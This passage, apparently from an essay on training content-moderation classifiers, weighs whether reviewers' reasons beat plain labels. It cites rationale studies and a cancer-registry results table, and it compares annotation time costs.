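Correcting the classifier's reasons will probably help because it identifies the actual mistake, in this case the quotation value. An update based only on the label that the vermin comment should stay up might train the classifier to treat "vermin" as harmless. To check for this, the test should include direct attacks that use the same words as the quotations. If both updates reduce false alarms on quoted abuse, but the update from plain labels also increases the number of direct attacks missed, the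 concept corrections were worth collecting.

Reasons can also apply to many examples at once. *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024) points out that an expert who approves a rule labels every example it covers. In *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (2018), people explained their labels in ordinary sentences, and software turned these into rules that it applied to unlabelled texts. Users trained classifiers with similar F1 scores up to 100 times faster than with labels alone. These gains came from general rules, so they may not carry over to reasons such as "this post quotes someone", which is a fact about one post.

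The closest test of reviewers' reasons comes from cancer registries and is less encouraging. Software there assigns a diagnosis code to pathology reports, and specialists check about 10% of its work. When they disagree with the code for the cancer's primary site, they enter the right one and highlight the words that support it. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, trained two text classifiers on 87,252 labelled reports, then added either the highlights or the same number of further labelled reports:

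| Added to the training data | Accuracy, basic model | Macro-F1, basic model | Accuracy, extended model | Macro-F1, extended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| 96,679 highlights | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| 96,679 further reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

The highlights helped a little, but additional labelled reports helped more. When Metzner and colleagues added only small sets of highlights (100 to 1,000 for common cancers), overall performance generally fell. They recommend that registries interested mainly in accuracy focus on labelling more reports.

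The comparison puts the highlights at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they averaged 14 words and came from reports already in the training data, while the further reports were new and full-length. The first two rows are closer to the test a platform needs, because they compare the same labelled reports with and without reasons. But a highlight only marks words, and the models treated each one as an extra short report. A concept correction may help more, because it trains the part of the classifier that made the mistake. Irony and quotation are also less of a problem in assigning diagnosis codes than in identifying abusive comments.

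Comparing equal numbers of posts ignores the moderators' time. *ER-Test* (2022) proposes a design that gives annotators the same amount of time for labels alone, explanations alone, or both. If a moderator needs 18 seconds to decide on a post and another nine to correct a concept, 1,000 posts with corrections take as long as 1,500 with decisions alone. A platform deciding how its moderators should spend their time should therefore also test the 1,000 corrected posts against the 1,500 uncorrected ones.
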